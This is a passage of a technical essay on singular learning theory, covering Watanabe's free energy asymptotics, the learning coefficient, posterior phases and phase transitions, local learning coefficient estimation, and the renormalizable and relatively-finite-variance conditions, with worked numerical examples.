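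The average free energy, after subtracting nL_n(w_0), is therefore at least −log Z(n/2) minus a constant. Jensen's inequality shows that it is at most −log Z(n). Halving n changes λ log n by λ log 2, which is a constant, so both bounds have the same two growing terms. Randomness in the data can therefore affect only the bounded remainder.

The result for a single dataset needs the resolved coordinates again. Write ξ_n for the fluctuation divided by its natural scale, so that

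nK_n = nK − √(nK) ξ_n

In the original coordinates, ξ_n is zero divided by zero on the optimal set, and its limit can depend on the direction of approach. For abx with c = 0, the limit changes sign from one quadrant to the next. In the resolved coordinates, the log likelihood ratio contains the factor u_1^(k_1) · … · u_d^(k_d), which cancels the zero in the denominator. ξ_n then has a definite value everywhere and converges, as n grows, to a random function with Gaussian values. With t = nK, the integrand becomes exp(−t + √t ξ_n), where n appears only through ξ_n. The particular dataset therefore determines R_n, while λ and m depend only on the model, the prior and the data source.

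The theorem's other conditions are mostly technical. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, with a boundary described by analytic functions. The log likelihood ratio must be analytic in the parameters and have enough finite moments. Tanh networks are analytic, but ReLU networks need a separate argument because they are not analytic at the kink where a unit switches on.

The formula can also be interpreted in terms of computer programs. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string the probability that a universal computer prints it when given random bits, which favours strings with short programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, construct one program that divides the parameter space into finer and finer cubes as it prints more data. The probability that it prints a given dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the marginal likelihood, at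 every sample size. Minus the logarithm of the Solomonoff probability is therefore at most nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. This is only an upper bound, since the data may have a much shorter program unrelated to the model.

### When λ is below d/2

If the prior density is positive at the optimal parameters, λ cannot exceed d/2. Near any optimal w_0, the excess loss is at most some constant times the squared distance from w_0. The good region therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

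Equality holds in the regular case, but λ is strictly smaller if the curvature at an optimum is zero in even one direction. The excess loss is analytic and never negative, so its expansion in that direction cannot start with a cubic term, and it rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. One such direction contributes at most ¼ to λ, compared with ½ for an ordinary direction. A direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing, as on the hyperbola of the abx network.

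The complexity term can be much smaller than Schwarz's penalty. The proof for the average includes an example of a network with one input, two tanh hidden units, one output and four weights, learning the zero function. The smallest ratio after resolution is (3 + 1)/6, so λ = 2/3, compared with d/2 = 2. At n = 1,000, the complexity term is 4.6 and Schwarz's penalty is 13.8.

For larger networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proves an upper bound. Suppose a network has M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, each with a bias, and that H_0 of those units would be enough to reproduce the source. Then

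λ ≤ ½ [H_0(M + N + 1) + (H − H_0) × min(M + 1, N)]

With ten inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, the network has 240 parameters, so d/2 is 120. If the source requires only five of the hidden units, the bound on λ is 37.5. Each necessary unit adds 6 to the bound, half its number of parameters, but each superfluous one adds only ½, because setting its single output weight to zero leaves its eleven other parameters free. So λ depends on the source as well as the network, and the same network can have a higher learning coefficient for a complicated source than for a simple one.

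The coefficient λ also affects prediction error. Adding one example to a sample of n raises the free energy, on average, by the expected loss on that example. If this loss has a regular expansion in n, it exceeds its minimum by λ/n to leading order. For the four-weight tanh network at n = 1,000, the excess is about 0.0007, compared with 0.002 for a regular model with four parameters. These figures are for predictions averaged over the posterior. In a singular model, a single fitted parameter vector generally does worse.

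### A prior that vanishes on the singular set

All these reductions depend on the prior giving weight to the degenerate parameters. A prior density that falls to zero there raises the exponents h_j, and so the ratios that determine λ. For the loss w1²w2² on the unit square, replacing the uniform prior with the density 4w1w2, which is zero on both axes, raises both ratios from 1/2 to 1, so λ = 1 = d/2. The volume becomes ε(1 + log 1/ε), and −log Z at n = 1,000 rises from 2.1 to 4.9. With the density 2w1, which is zero only on the axis w1 = 0, just one ratio rises. λ stays at 1/2 because the prior still gives weight to the other axis, but m falls to 1.

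Jeffreys' prior, which Balasubramanian recommended, is an important case of this kind, because its density is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is degenerate. For abx, the matrix is degenerate everywhere, so the prior does not exist. Watanabe proves that λ is at least d/2 when the prior exists and some parameter reproduces the source. For networks with one hidden layer, λ is exactly d/2 and m is 1, even if the source needs fewer hidden units than the network has.

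Schwarz's penalty is then correct for a singular model, but the model loses its predictive advantage. Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys' prior is useful for identifying the right model, but that a positive prior is better for predicting new data. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* notes that a prior that vanishes at singularities can even raise λ above d/2. The learning coefficient is a purely geometric property of the loss only if the prior density is positive on the optimal set.

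## From 2009: dividing the parameter space into phases

Watanabe's formula for a whole network includes only the lowest loss in parameter space. It omits any region whose best parameter is slightly worse, even if that region holds most of the posterior after a million examples. Such regions matter because, as Watanabe remarks in the 2024 review, even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. Comparing regions requires a separate free energy for each. Chen and colleagues trace the method to two of Watanabe's books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). The 2024 review summarizes the argument.

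### Splitting the prior

The first step is to write the prior as a sum of K smooth functions, none of them ever negative:

φ(w) = φ_1(w) + φ_2(w) + … + φ_K(w)

Each φ_k is positive only in its own part of parameter space, though neighbouring parts may overlap. For example, if the prior φ covers the interval from −2 to 2, φ_1 could equal φ to the left of −0.1 and fall smoothly to zero at 0.1, with φ_2 = φ − φ_1. Parameters between −0.1 and 0.1 then belong partly to each piece. Because each φ_k is smooth, it meets the conditions that the review places on a prior.

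The marginal likelihood splits in the same way:

Z_n = Z_{n,1} + Z_{n,2} + … + Z_{n,K}

Z_{n,k} = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ_k(w) dw

Minus the logarithm of Z_{n,k} is the local free energy of piece k, F_{n,k}, with its prior mass included. Each integral has the same form as the marginal likelihood of a complete model, with φ_k in place of the prior. The free energy formula therefore applies to each piece:

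F_{n,k} = nL(w_k) + λ_k log n + O(log log n)

Here w_k is a parameter with the lowest population loss in the piece, and λ_k is the learning coefficient computed from that piece alone. The last term covers the multiplicity's contribution and all smaller terms.

It remains to recover the free energy of the whole network. A sum of K positive numbers is at least as large as the largest of them and at most K times as large. Taking minus the logarithm reverses the order and gives

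min_k F_{n,k} − log K ≤ F_n ≤ min_k F_{n,k}

This holds at every sample size, without any approximation. With ten pieces, F_n is at most 2.3 below the smallest local free energy, even when the free energies themselves run into the thousands. Combining the bound with the local formula gives

F_n = min_k [nL(w_k) + λ_k log n] + O(log log n)

The posterior probability of piece k is Z_{n,k}/Z_n = exp(F_n − F_{n,k}), so the piece with the lowest local free energy is the most probable. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection, because the posterior "selects" the phase that contains most of its mass.

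The most probable piece may still have less than half of the total probability. A piece whose free energy is 5 above the lowest has less than one per cent of the best piece's probability, but a thousand such pieces together have 6.7 times the probability of the best one. This is consistent with the bound, since log 1,000 is 6.9. Dividing the space into a few phases is therefore more informative than dividing it into thousands of small cells.

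### Prior mass and posterior odds

Chen and colleagues separate the prior mass of each phase from the rest. For a phase α occupying the region W_α, let V_α be the integral of φ_α. Dividing φ_α by V_α gives a proper prior on the region, and the free energy under that prior, F_n(W_α), is a local free energy with the prior mass excluded. The free energy of the network is then

F_n = −log Σ_α exp(−F_n(W_α) − v_α), with v_α = −log V_α

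If a phase has one per cent of the prior mass, v_α is 4.6.

Suppose we extend a region to include parameters with very high loss, doubling its prior mass. The extra parameters add almost nothing to the integral of the likelihood. The normalised prior is now half as dense around the good parameters, so F_n(W_α) rises by log 2, while v_α falls by log 2. Their sum and the region's posterior probability do not change. Comparing F_n(W_α) alone would therefore favour regions with tighter boundaries.

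For two phases A and B, the posterior odds are

P(A)/P(B) = exp(F_{n,B} − F_{n,A}) = (V_A/V_B) × exp(F_n(W_B) − F_n(W_A))

The free energies in the first expression include the prior mass, and those in the second exclude it. Substituting the local formula gives the logarithm of the odds:

log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

plus the prior and other smaller terms. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive the same expression from disjoint regions instead of overlapping ones.

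### Two phases that change places

Suppose phase A has a lowest loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while phase B has a lowest loss of 0.08 and λ = 5. All other terms, including the prior mass, are equal.

| n | A: 0.10n + 2 log n | B: 0.08n + 5 log n | Lower free energy | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 31.0 | A by 11.8 | 135,000 to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 114.5 | A by 0.7 | 2 to 1 for A |
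| 2,000 | 215.2 | 198.0 | B by 17.2 | 29 million to 1 for B |

The free energies are equal when 0.02n = 3 log n, at about n = 1,042. Watanabe calls such a jump of the posterior from one neighbourhood to another a phase transition. Here the jump takes a few hundred examples, as the odds go from 20 to 1 for A at about n = 865 to 20 to 1 for B at about n = 1,215.

If the constant terms are equal, the crossing depends only on the ratio of the difference in λ to the difference in loss. Chen and colleagues write the condition as n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL, which is 150 in this example. Halving the difference in loss to 0.01 moves the crossing from n = 1,042 to about 2,325. A difference in the constant terms has a smaller effect, and giving A 20 times the prior mass of B would move the crossing only to about 1,215. If B had a lower loss, λ and constant term than A, it would have the lower free energy at every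 sample size, and there would be no transition.

These figures use population losses, but the posterior depends on the empirical losses. Let σ be the standard deviation, over single examples, of the difference in log likelihood between w_A and w_B. The difference in nL_n then varies between datasets by about σ√n. With σ = 0.2, this is 6.3 at n = 1,000, far more than A's average lead of 0.7, so the crossing points for two datasets from the same source can be several hundred examples apart. Chen and colleagues state the local formula with L_n but often replace it with L to compare phases. This gives a typical crossing point, which may be far from the one for a particular dataset.

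Chen and colleagues also point out that the free energy formula holds in the limit of large n, where the phase with the lowest loss always has the lowest free energy, yet a transition happens at finite n. It may be hard to settle by theory alone whether the formula is accurate enough there. For the loss w1²w2² on the unit square, λ log n is 3.5 at n = 1,000, while the exact value of −log Z is 2.1. An error of that size in one phase would move the crossing between A and B by about 80 examples, but at a crossing near n = 20, the neglected terms could easily change which phase has the lower free energy.

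With more than two phases, some may never have the lowest free energy. If a third phase C has a loss of 0.085 and λ = 3, A has the lowest free energy until about n = 400, then C until about n = 3,230, and then B. If C instead has a loss of 0.095 and λ = 4, A or B always has a lower free energy than C. For phases with equal constants, Chen and colleagues derive a general pattern in which each successive transition lowers the loss by less per unit increase in λ. In the first example, the transition from A to C lowers the loss by 0.015 per unit, and the transition from C to B lowers it by 0.0025.

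A transition can also lower λ. If two phases have the same loss, the smaller terms in the free energy determine which one dominates, as Lee and colleagues note. Suppose one phase has λ = 5 and the other has λ = 3, but the first phase's constant term is lower by 10, perhaps because it has more prior mass. The second phase has the lower free energy once 2 log n exceeds 10, at about n = 148.

During a transition, averages over the posterior mix two kinds of solution. Lee and colleagues use this to look for transitions in the posterior covariance between the losses on two examples. The difference between the phases contributes a term to that covariance equal to P(A)P(B) times the difference in average loss between the phases on one example, times the same difference on the other. P(A)P(B) is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.045 when they are 20 to 1. The between-phase term therefore peaks near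 the crossing, most strongly for examples on which the phases' average losses differ most.

Watanabe notes that the phase with the lowest free energy does not always predict best. If predictions average over the posterior within a phase, the expected loss on the next example is approximately L + λ/n. This is 0.10 + 2/n for A and 0.08 + 5/n for B, so B predicts better once n exceeds 150. Yet the posterior puts more weight on A until about n = 1,042, because the free energy adds up the losses on all earlier predictions, and B's early predictions were worse than A's. At n = 500, the expected losses are 0.104 for A and 0.090 for B, but the odds are about 5,700 to 1 in favor of A.

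### What may count as a phase

Watanabe's bound holds for any division of the prior, but for the local formula Chen and colleagues require a finite number of closed and bounded regions whose interiors cover the parameter space, with boundaries described by inequalities between analytic functions. Each region must have a parameter in its interior that attains the region's lowest population loss, and must satisfy the variance condition discussed in the next section.

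The one-weight loss L(w) = ½w² shows why the minimiser must be in the interior of the region. The region from 0.5 to 1.5 excludes the minimum at zero, so its lowest loss is 0.125, at the edge w = 0.5, where the slope is 0.5. The integral over the region is therefore about exp(−0.125n) × 2/n, which corresponds to λ = 1, whereas the true minimum has λ = ½. If the edge moves to 0.4, the lowest loss falls to 0.08. These values result from where the region is cut and don't describe a solution inside it.

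A region can contain many minimisers, and λ may differ between them. Lau and colleagues state that the region's λ is the smallest of their values. The partition argument explains why. If we divide the region into small pieces around different minimisers, all with the same loss, each piece contributes an amount proportional to n^(−λ), up to logarithms, so the pieces with the smallest λ dominate as n grows.

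For the excess loss w1²w2⁴, the minimisers are the points on the two axes. Near (0, 1) the loss behaves like w1², so λ = ½, and near (1, 0) it behaves like w2⁴, so λ = ¼. A region around (0, 1) has λ = ½ if it doesn't touch the w1-axis, but λ = ¼ if it is large enough to include the origin. The size of a region can therefore affect its λ, but only by changing which minimisers it contains.

Symmetric copies of a solution all have the same local free energy if the prior has the same symmetry. Grouping M copies into one phase lowers its free energy by log M, the same correction that MacKay made. This correction usually cancels when comparing two solutions of one network, but not if they have different numbers of copies. For example, a solution with three different hidden units has six orderings, while a solution in which two of the three units have identical weights has only three. The second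 solution's free energy is therefore lowered by log 2, or about 0.7, less than the first's.

Grouping copies also keeps K small. In MacKay's case of a tanh network with ten hidden units, treating each copy as a separate phase would make log K about 22 for a single kind of solution. Chen and colleagues avoid this by defining regions by properties that the symmetries preserve. Their network passes six inputs through two hidden dimensions, so its weights form six arrows in a plane. Each region is defined by how many arrows form the corners of the surrounding polygon and how many biases are positive. Rotating the arrows or reordering the inputs keeps a parameter in the same region.

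### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues defined λ for a single solution in work released in 2023 and published in 2025. Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and take a closed ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) follows the same volume law as for a whole network. The exponent in this law, λ(w*), is the local learning coefficient, and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. If w* is a global minimum and the ball covers the whole parameter space, the exponent is the ordinary learning coefficient.

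Restricting the prior to the ball gives a smaller model. Watanabe's free energy formula applies to this model, with coefficients λ(w*) and m(w*), if the variance condition holds, the prior density at w* is positive, and w* is at least as degenerate as the other minimisers in the ball. Including or excluding the ball's prior mass changes only the constant term.

A low λ(w*) means that the solution takes little information to specify within this particular network. It need not mean that the function is simple in any wider sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-weight model that mixes two fixed functions:

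f(x, w) = w⁸ f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f_2(x), with w between 0 and 1

Here f_1 might be the identity function and f_2 a random lookup table. If f_2 generates the data, the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If f_1 generates the data, the excess loss is proportional to (1 − w⁸)², which is quadratic near w = 1, so λ = ½. If both constants of proportionality are 1, the excess loss is below 0.0001 on 56 per cent of the interval in the first case and on about 0.13 per cent in the second. The lookup table is much easier to represent in this model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since weights in a real network seem more like the source code of an algorithm than a setting that mixes two ready-made functions. They think λ might track a broader kind of simplicity in neural networks, but they have no proof.

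Computing λ(w*) exactly is rarely possible, so Lau and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights fluctuate around w*. Raising the likelihood to a power β has the same effect as replacing n with nβ. The free energy is then about nβL(w*) + λ log(nβ). Its derivative with respect to nβ is the average loss, which therefore exceeds L(w*) by λ/(nβ). Multiplying the excess by nβ gives the estimate:

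λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n

With n = 10,000, nβ is 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of 10.9.

The average runs over parameters drawn by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps computed from small batches of data. A quadratic penalty on the distance from w* replaces the ball. Lau and colleagues tested the method on networks without nonlinearities, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions found by SGD. Most other architectures have no known exact values to check against. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that a suitably chosen penalty gives the same coefficient as the ball.

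### Saddles

The definition fails if every ball around w* contains a parameter with lower loss. For example, in the abx network with c = 1, the loss relative to the origin is −ab + ½a²b². This is negative in the half of any small ball around the origin where a and b have the same sign. These parameters satisfy L(w) < L(0) + ε for every positive ε, so V(ε) approaches half the volume of the ball instead of zero as ε shrinks. The exponent would be 0, as it would at any other saddle, whatever its shape.

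A region around a saddle still has a free energy, and for a while it may behave like that of a proper phase. Suppose the loss in a square region is

L(u, v) = L_0 + u² − 0.001v², with u and v between −1 and 1

and the prior is uniform. The loss rises steeply with u and falls very gently with v. If v had no effect at all, the region would have λ = ½. The table compares the actual region with that flat approximation.

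| n | Free energy below the flat approximation | Share of the region's posterior where v is beyond ±½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 99.9% |

At n = 100 the data confine u but hardly distinguish values of v, so half of the region's posterior lies in the outer half of the range, as it would with a flat loss. At n = 10,000 nearly all of it lies at the edges, v = −1 and v = 1. The free energy then grows like n(L_0 − 0.001) + (3/2) log n, so the edges determine both the loss and the coefficient of log n.

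If δ is the largest drop in loss within the region, the saddle's loss and shape describe the region only while nδ is small, so up to about n = 1/δ. But n must also be large enough for the data to confine the uphill directions. In this example, the useful range of n is perhaps a few dozen to several hundred. Narrowing the region to v between −0.1 and 0.1 reduces δ by a factor of 100 and raises the upper limit on n by the same factor. It also cuts the region's prior mass to a tenth, which adds 2.3 to its free energy.

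The saddle in the abx network has no such range. In the square where a and b lie between −½ and ½, the loss falls by as much as 0.22 in some directions and rises by as much as 0.28 in others. By the time there is enough data to rule out the uphill parameters, the posterior has also shifted towards the downhill corners. A saddle makes a useful phase only if its downhill directions are much gentler than its uphill ones.

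Chen and colleagues use a practical test that would also work for saddles. They draw samples from the posterior at the sample sizes n of interest and check that most samples in a region are close to its critical point. They consider their choice of phases appropriate only for that range of n.

A negative estimate λ̂ can indicate that w* is a saddle, because parameters sampled around a saddle can have a lower average loss than w*. But it does not prove that w* is a saddle. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at some highly degenerate critical points and could correct them by adjusting the sampler's step size.

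### Where to draw the boundaries

A reader of one online introduction to the theory asked whether you could just choose a region that contains every singularity, since it would be sure to have the lowest free energy. The author agreed that it would, but said this would be uninteresting. People who calculate local free energies have a reason for picking particular phases, and they want to show how the geometry varies across parameter space.

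The reply is correct about posterior probability. Merging A and B gives a region whose probability is the sum of theirs, and the merged region has no transition at n = 1,042. Both descriptions of the posterior are accurate, but the coarser one omits the transition between A and B.

The exact boundary also matters less as n grows, if it passes only through parameters with high loss. Suppose every parameter near the boundary has a loss at least 0.05 above the minimum on either side. At n = 1,000 the likelihood there is smaller by a factor of at least e^50, so moving the boundary a little has no noticeable effect on either phase's probability.

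The objection is stronger when a boundary cuts through a set of equally good parameters. For c = 1 and the uniform prior used earlier, the positive branch of the abx hyperbola runs from a = ½ to a = 2, and the posterior along it is proportional to 1/a. A cut at a = 1 splits the probability equally, while a cut at a = 1.5 splits it 79 per cent to 21 per cent. Both sides have the same loss and the same λ, so the posterior never concentrates on one side, however much data is collected. Each side also has minimisers in its interior, as Chen and colleagues require. Building each phase around a whole critical set rules out such cuts.

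Dividing a critical set can still be informative if λ or m varies along it. For c = 0, the two axes form a single critical set, but m is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. Treating them as one phase would hide the posterior's slow shift towards the origin as n grows.

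## 2010 to 2020: what changes when no parameter is exactly right

A data source is realizable if some parameter of the network reproduces it exactly. Real data rarely come from such a source, and Watanabe repeats the statisticians' premise that all models are wrong. The local free energy of a phase is roughly nL + λ log n in both cases, though this formula can fail when no parameter is exact. Different terms determine which phase is preferred in each case.

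### What decides between phases

Suppose that the source is realizable and that two phases, A and B, each contain a true parameter. All true parameters give the same distribution, so they have the same empirical loss on every dataset, and the terms in n cancel exactly. The posterior odds are then

P(A)/P(B) ≈ C n^(λ_B − λ_A) (log n)^(m_A − m_B)

where C collects the prior masses and the other terms that do not grow. If A's λ is lower by ½, a hundredfold increase in n multiplies the odds for A by about ten. If the two values of λ are equal, the phase with the higher multiplicity gains, but only slowly. If the multiplicities are equal too, only C is left, and more data will not make the posterior settle on one phase.

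A phase without a true parameter loses posterior weight much faster, because its disadvantage in fit grows exponentially with n. A lower λ can offset this for a while, but the advantage it gives grows only as a power of n.

If the source is not realizable, every phase has a loss above the entropy, and different phases usually have different lowest losses. The phase with the lowest loss eventually has the lowest free energy, whatever its λ, but this may require far more data than is available. For example, a phase whose loss is higher by 0.0001 and whose λ is lower by 10 has the lower free energy until about n = 1.4 million, if the constants are equal. Instead of determining which perfectly fitting solution is preferred, as it does for a realizable source, λ determines how much data is needed before a more complex phase with a better fit is preferred.

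### A condition for each phase

If a phase's lowest loss is above the lowest loss of the whole network, none of its parameters reproduces the source, so the source is non-realizable for that phase even if a parameter in another phase reproduces it. A source that is realizable for the whole network therefore guarantees the free energy formula only for phases that contain a true parameter, and every other phase needs its own condition. Chen and colleagues assume such a condition for each of their phases. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, need a similar condition for local minima that are not global.

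Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, set out such a condition. Let w_0 be a best parameter and p_0 the distribution it gives. The model and the source are renormalizable if, for some constant A > 0 and all w with p_w close to p_0,

L(w) − L(w_0) ≥ A · D(p_0 ‖ p_w)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_0/p_w) over data from p_0. It is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. So the loss must rise at least in proportion to the change in the model's predictions.

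Later work mostly uses a closely related condition called relatively finite variance. With f = log(p_0/p_w), and averages taken over the actual source, it requires

E[f] ≥ c · E[f²]

for some constant c > 0. The left side is the excess loss. Near the optimum, E[f²] is almost equal to the variance of f, because the square of a small mean is negligible. The two conditions are similar because D is about half the average of f² under p_0 when f is small.

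Watanabe shows that the renormalizable condition holds in two cases:

- If the source is realizable, p_0 is the source itself. The excess loss then equals D, and A = 1 works.
- If the source is regular for the model, the excess loss near the single best parameter is at least some multiple of the squared distance from it, while D is at most some other multiple.

A source that is neither realizable nor regular may satisfy the condition or violate it. The abx network can satisfy it even when it fits badly. For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian and the data follow y = x² plus noise of variance one, the best line through the origin has slope zero, so the best parameters are the two crossing axes, where ab = 0. The excess loss is ½(ab)² and E[f²] is about 16(ab)², a ratio of about 32, compared with 2 for a source that the network can reproduce. The random part of the empirical loss is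 therefore larger, but it still shrinks along with the excess loss, and the free energy formula holds with the usual λ and m.

The condition holds here because the functions cx form a straight line in the space of all functions, and moving away from the best point on a straight line always increases the loss in proportion to the squared distance moved. The condition can fail only if the model's set of functions bends towards the source.

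### A curve that bends around the source

Watanabe's counterexample has a single parameter. The data are pairs of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so their distribution is centred at the origin. The model also describes Gaussian pairs with unit variance, but with the centre at

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

The population loss is a constant plus half the squared distance from this centre to the origin. That squared distance is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1), which is a⁴ + 1. The best parameter is a = 0, which puts the centre at (0, 1), and the excess loss is a⁴/2.

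The centre moves sideways roughly in proportion to a, so D(p_0 ‖ p_a) is about a²/2. Near a = 0, the curve of possible centres almost coincides with a circle around the source, so moving along it changes the predictions much more than the loss. At a = 0.1, D is 100 times the excess loss, and the ratio grows without limit as a approaches zero, so no constant A satisfies the condition.

With n examples, the empirical excess loss multiplied by n is

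na⁴/2 − √n aξ

plus a smaller random term. Here ξ is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2na³ = √n ξ, so the minimum is at

a* = (ξ / 2√n)^(1/3)

Substituting this back gives a minimum value of −(3/2)na*⁴, or about −0.60 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3). The free energy therefore contains a negative term of order n^(1/3), which outgrows any multiple of log n. For a sample with ξ = 1, this term is about −6 at n = 1,000 and −60 at n = 1,000,000, while λ log n is only 1.7 and 3.5, since the exponent for a quartic loss is λ = ¼.

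The posterior is also centred away from the best parameter, a = 0. At n = 1,000 with ξ = 1, its centre is near a = 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.05, so the best parameter is about five standard deviations away. With ξ = −1, the centre would be near −0.25. The centre approaches zero only as n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Watanabe finds that the excess prediction loss shrinks as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. The functional variance, which sums the posterior variance of each example's log likelihood, grows as n^(1/3), whereas its mean approaches a constant under the renormalizable condition.

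When phases compete, a phase with such a shape therefore has an advantage that λ does not measure. The dip averages about 0.49n^(1/3), which is enough to offset a loss higher by 0.001 until about n = 11,000, all else being equal. A difference in loss eventually outweighs the dip because it is multiplied by n.

An exact failure requires the curve to bend by just the right amount, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. A near failure requires less of a coincidence. If the excess loss is ½κa² + ½a⁴ with a small positive κ, the source is regular for the model and the condition holds. But for ξ = 1, the quadratic part dominates only from about n = 1/(4κ³), which is 250,000 examples when κ = 0.01. The dip then levels off at ξ²/(2κ), which is 50. This is part of the bounded remainder in the theorem, yet it is as large as the effect of a difference of 4 in λ at that sample size. Satisfying the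 condition with a very small constant therefore does not help much at realistic sample sizes.

### Two different functions with the same lowest loss

The condition also fails if two different functions share the lowest loss. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) give a one-line proof in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. Let f be the log likelihood ratio between the two best parameters. The condition requires the mean of f to be at least a positive constant times the mean of f². But the mean of f is zero because the two losses are equal, and the mean of f² is positive because the predictions differ.

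The example is a single logistic neuron with output σ(ax + b) and inputs distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. The target function rises linearly from 0 to 1 between x = −2 and x = −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls linearly back to 0 at x = 2. A logistic neuron cannot both rise and fall, so the best it can do is fit one slope of this trapezoid and miss the other. The optimum at (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) fits the rise, and the one at (−5.13, 7.71) fits the fall. They are mirror images, so their population losses are identical.

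When two functions are equally good on average, one of them will usually fit a particular sample better. Nagayasu and Watanabe split the parameter space into regions, each with only one best function, and assume the variance condition inside each region. The usual formula then applies to each region, with that region's own empirical loss. By the central limit theorem, nL_n at the best parameter of a region differs from nL by √n times a mean-zero Gaussian variable. The free energy of the whole model is close to that of the region with the lower empirical loss on the sample, so its average is below the average for either region.

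Let s be the standard deviation, over single examples, of the log likelihood ratio between the two functions. The difference between the two values of nL_n then has a standard deviation of s√n. The positive part of a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation s has a mean of s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This gives

E[F_n] = nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1), with μ = s/√(2π)

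where λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the regions, weighted by the probability that each has the lowest empirical loss. In the neuron's case both optima are ordinary quadratic minima in two dimensions, so λ̂ = m̂ = 1.

The paper tests the formula with noise of standard deviation 0.2. At each of six sample sizes from 100 to 600, it averages the free energy, computed on a grid, over between 10,000 and 60,000 simulated datasets. The averages followed the predicted curve, and the gap between them, which should be the constant term, did not grow with n. At this noise level, numerical integration gives s ≈ 4.4 and μ ≈ 1.8. Between n = 100 and n = 600, the term −μ√n falls by about 26 while log n rises by only 1.8, so the new term would be hard to miss in this experiment. The paper gives a prior for a that covers only 0 to 20, which would exclude one of the optima. This range is probably a misprint,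 because the √n term would vanish with a single optimum.

The mean prediction loss in the same analysis is L(w_0) − μ/(2√n), which is lower than the loss at either optimum. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to the posterior's shift towards the function that happens to suit the sample. That shift explains the lower free energy but not the better predictions, because both functions predict new data equally well on average. The gain must therefore come from samples that leave the posterior divided between the two functions, where averaging two different predictions gives a lower expected loss than using either alone. The probability of a divided posterior shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as the gain.

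An exact tie depends on an exact symmetry in the data, as in the trapezoid. But two functions behave as if tied while n times their difference in loss is smaller than s√n, one standard deviation of the noise. With s = 4.4, a difference of 0.01 reaches that threshold only at about n = 200,000.

### Near a switch, the sample can decide

The same noise of size s√n makes the crossing point of any two phases with different functions vary between datasets. The phase that is behind on average sometimes comes out ahead, and how often this happens depends on the size of the noise relative to the average lead.

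Suppose phase A is simpler and phase B fits better. B's loss is lower by ΔL = 0.02 and its λ is higher by Δλ = 1.5, with s = 0.2 and all other terms equal. On average, the two free energies cross at about n = 460.

| n | B's advantage in loss, nΔL | B's complexity cost, Δλ log n | Noise, s√n | Samples in which B is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 8% |
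| 500 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 99.9% |

At n = 500, B's average lead is 0.7, and the noise is more than six times as large. So two researchers with different samples of 500 from the same source could easily find the posterior in different phases, even if neither made a mistake.

The more probable phase can also switch more than once as a single dataset grows. Around n = 500, another hundred examples shift the log odds towards B by 1.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. An experimenter who averages over many datasets will see a gradual transition even if the posterior for each dataset changes abruptly.

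The effect of the noise depends on s, which for realizable sources is tied to the difference in loss. Watanabe shows that the variance of the log likelihood ratio near a true parameter is about twice its mean. If B contains a true parameter and A's best function is close to it, then s² ≈ 2ΔL. The values in the table satisfy this, since 0.2² = 2 × 0.02. At the average crossing, nΔL equals Δλ log n, so the noise is about √(2Δλ log n). For Δλ = 1.5, the noise is 4.3, nearly half of the 9.2 that nΔL and Δλ log n each equal. For Δλ = 100 and a crossing at n = 10,000, it is 43 out of 921. Phases that differ greatly in complexity therefore switch at a more predictable sample size.

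Non-realizable sources have no such link, because two functions can make very different errors and still have nearly the same loss, as the two fits to the trapezoid do. If s were 1 instead of 0.2, the noise at n = 500 would be 22, and B would be ahead in only 74 per cent of samples at n = 2,000.

<br>

### When λ can decide and when it cannot

A theorem from economics gives a cleaner result, with odds that depend on λ and no noise of order √n. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies a person who learns from data that several explanations fit equally well. In the main example, a worker with a disappointing career has an unknown ability q and unknown circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The worker's model predicts two noisy outcomes with means q(c − d) and q(q − c), for a known constant d, and the true means are both zero. The excess loss is

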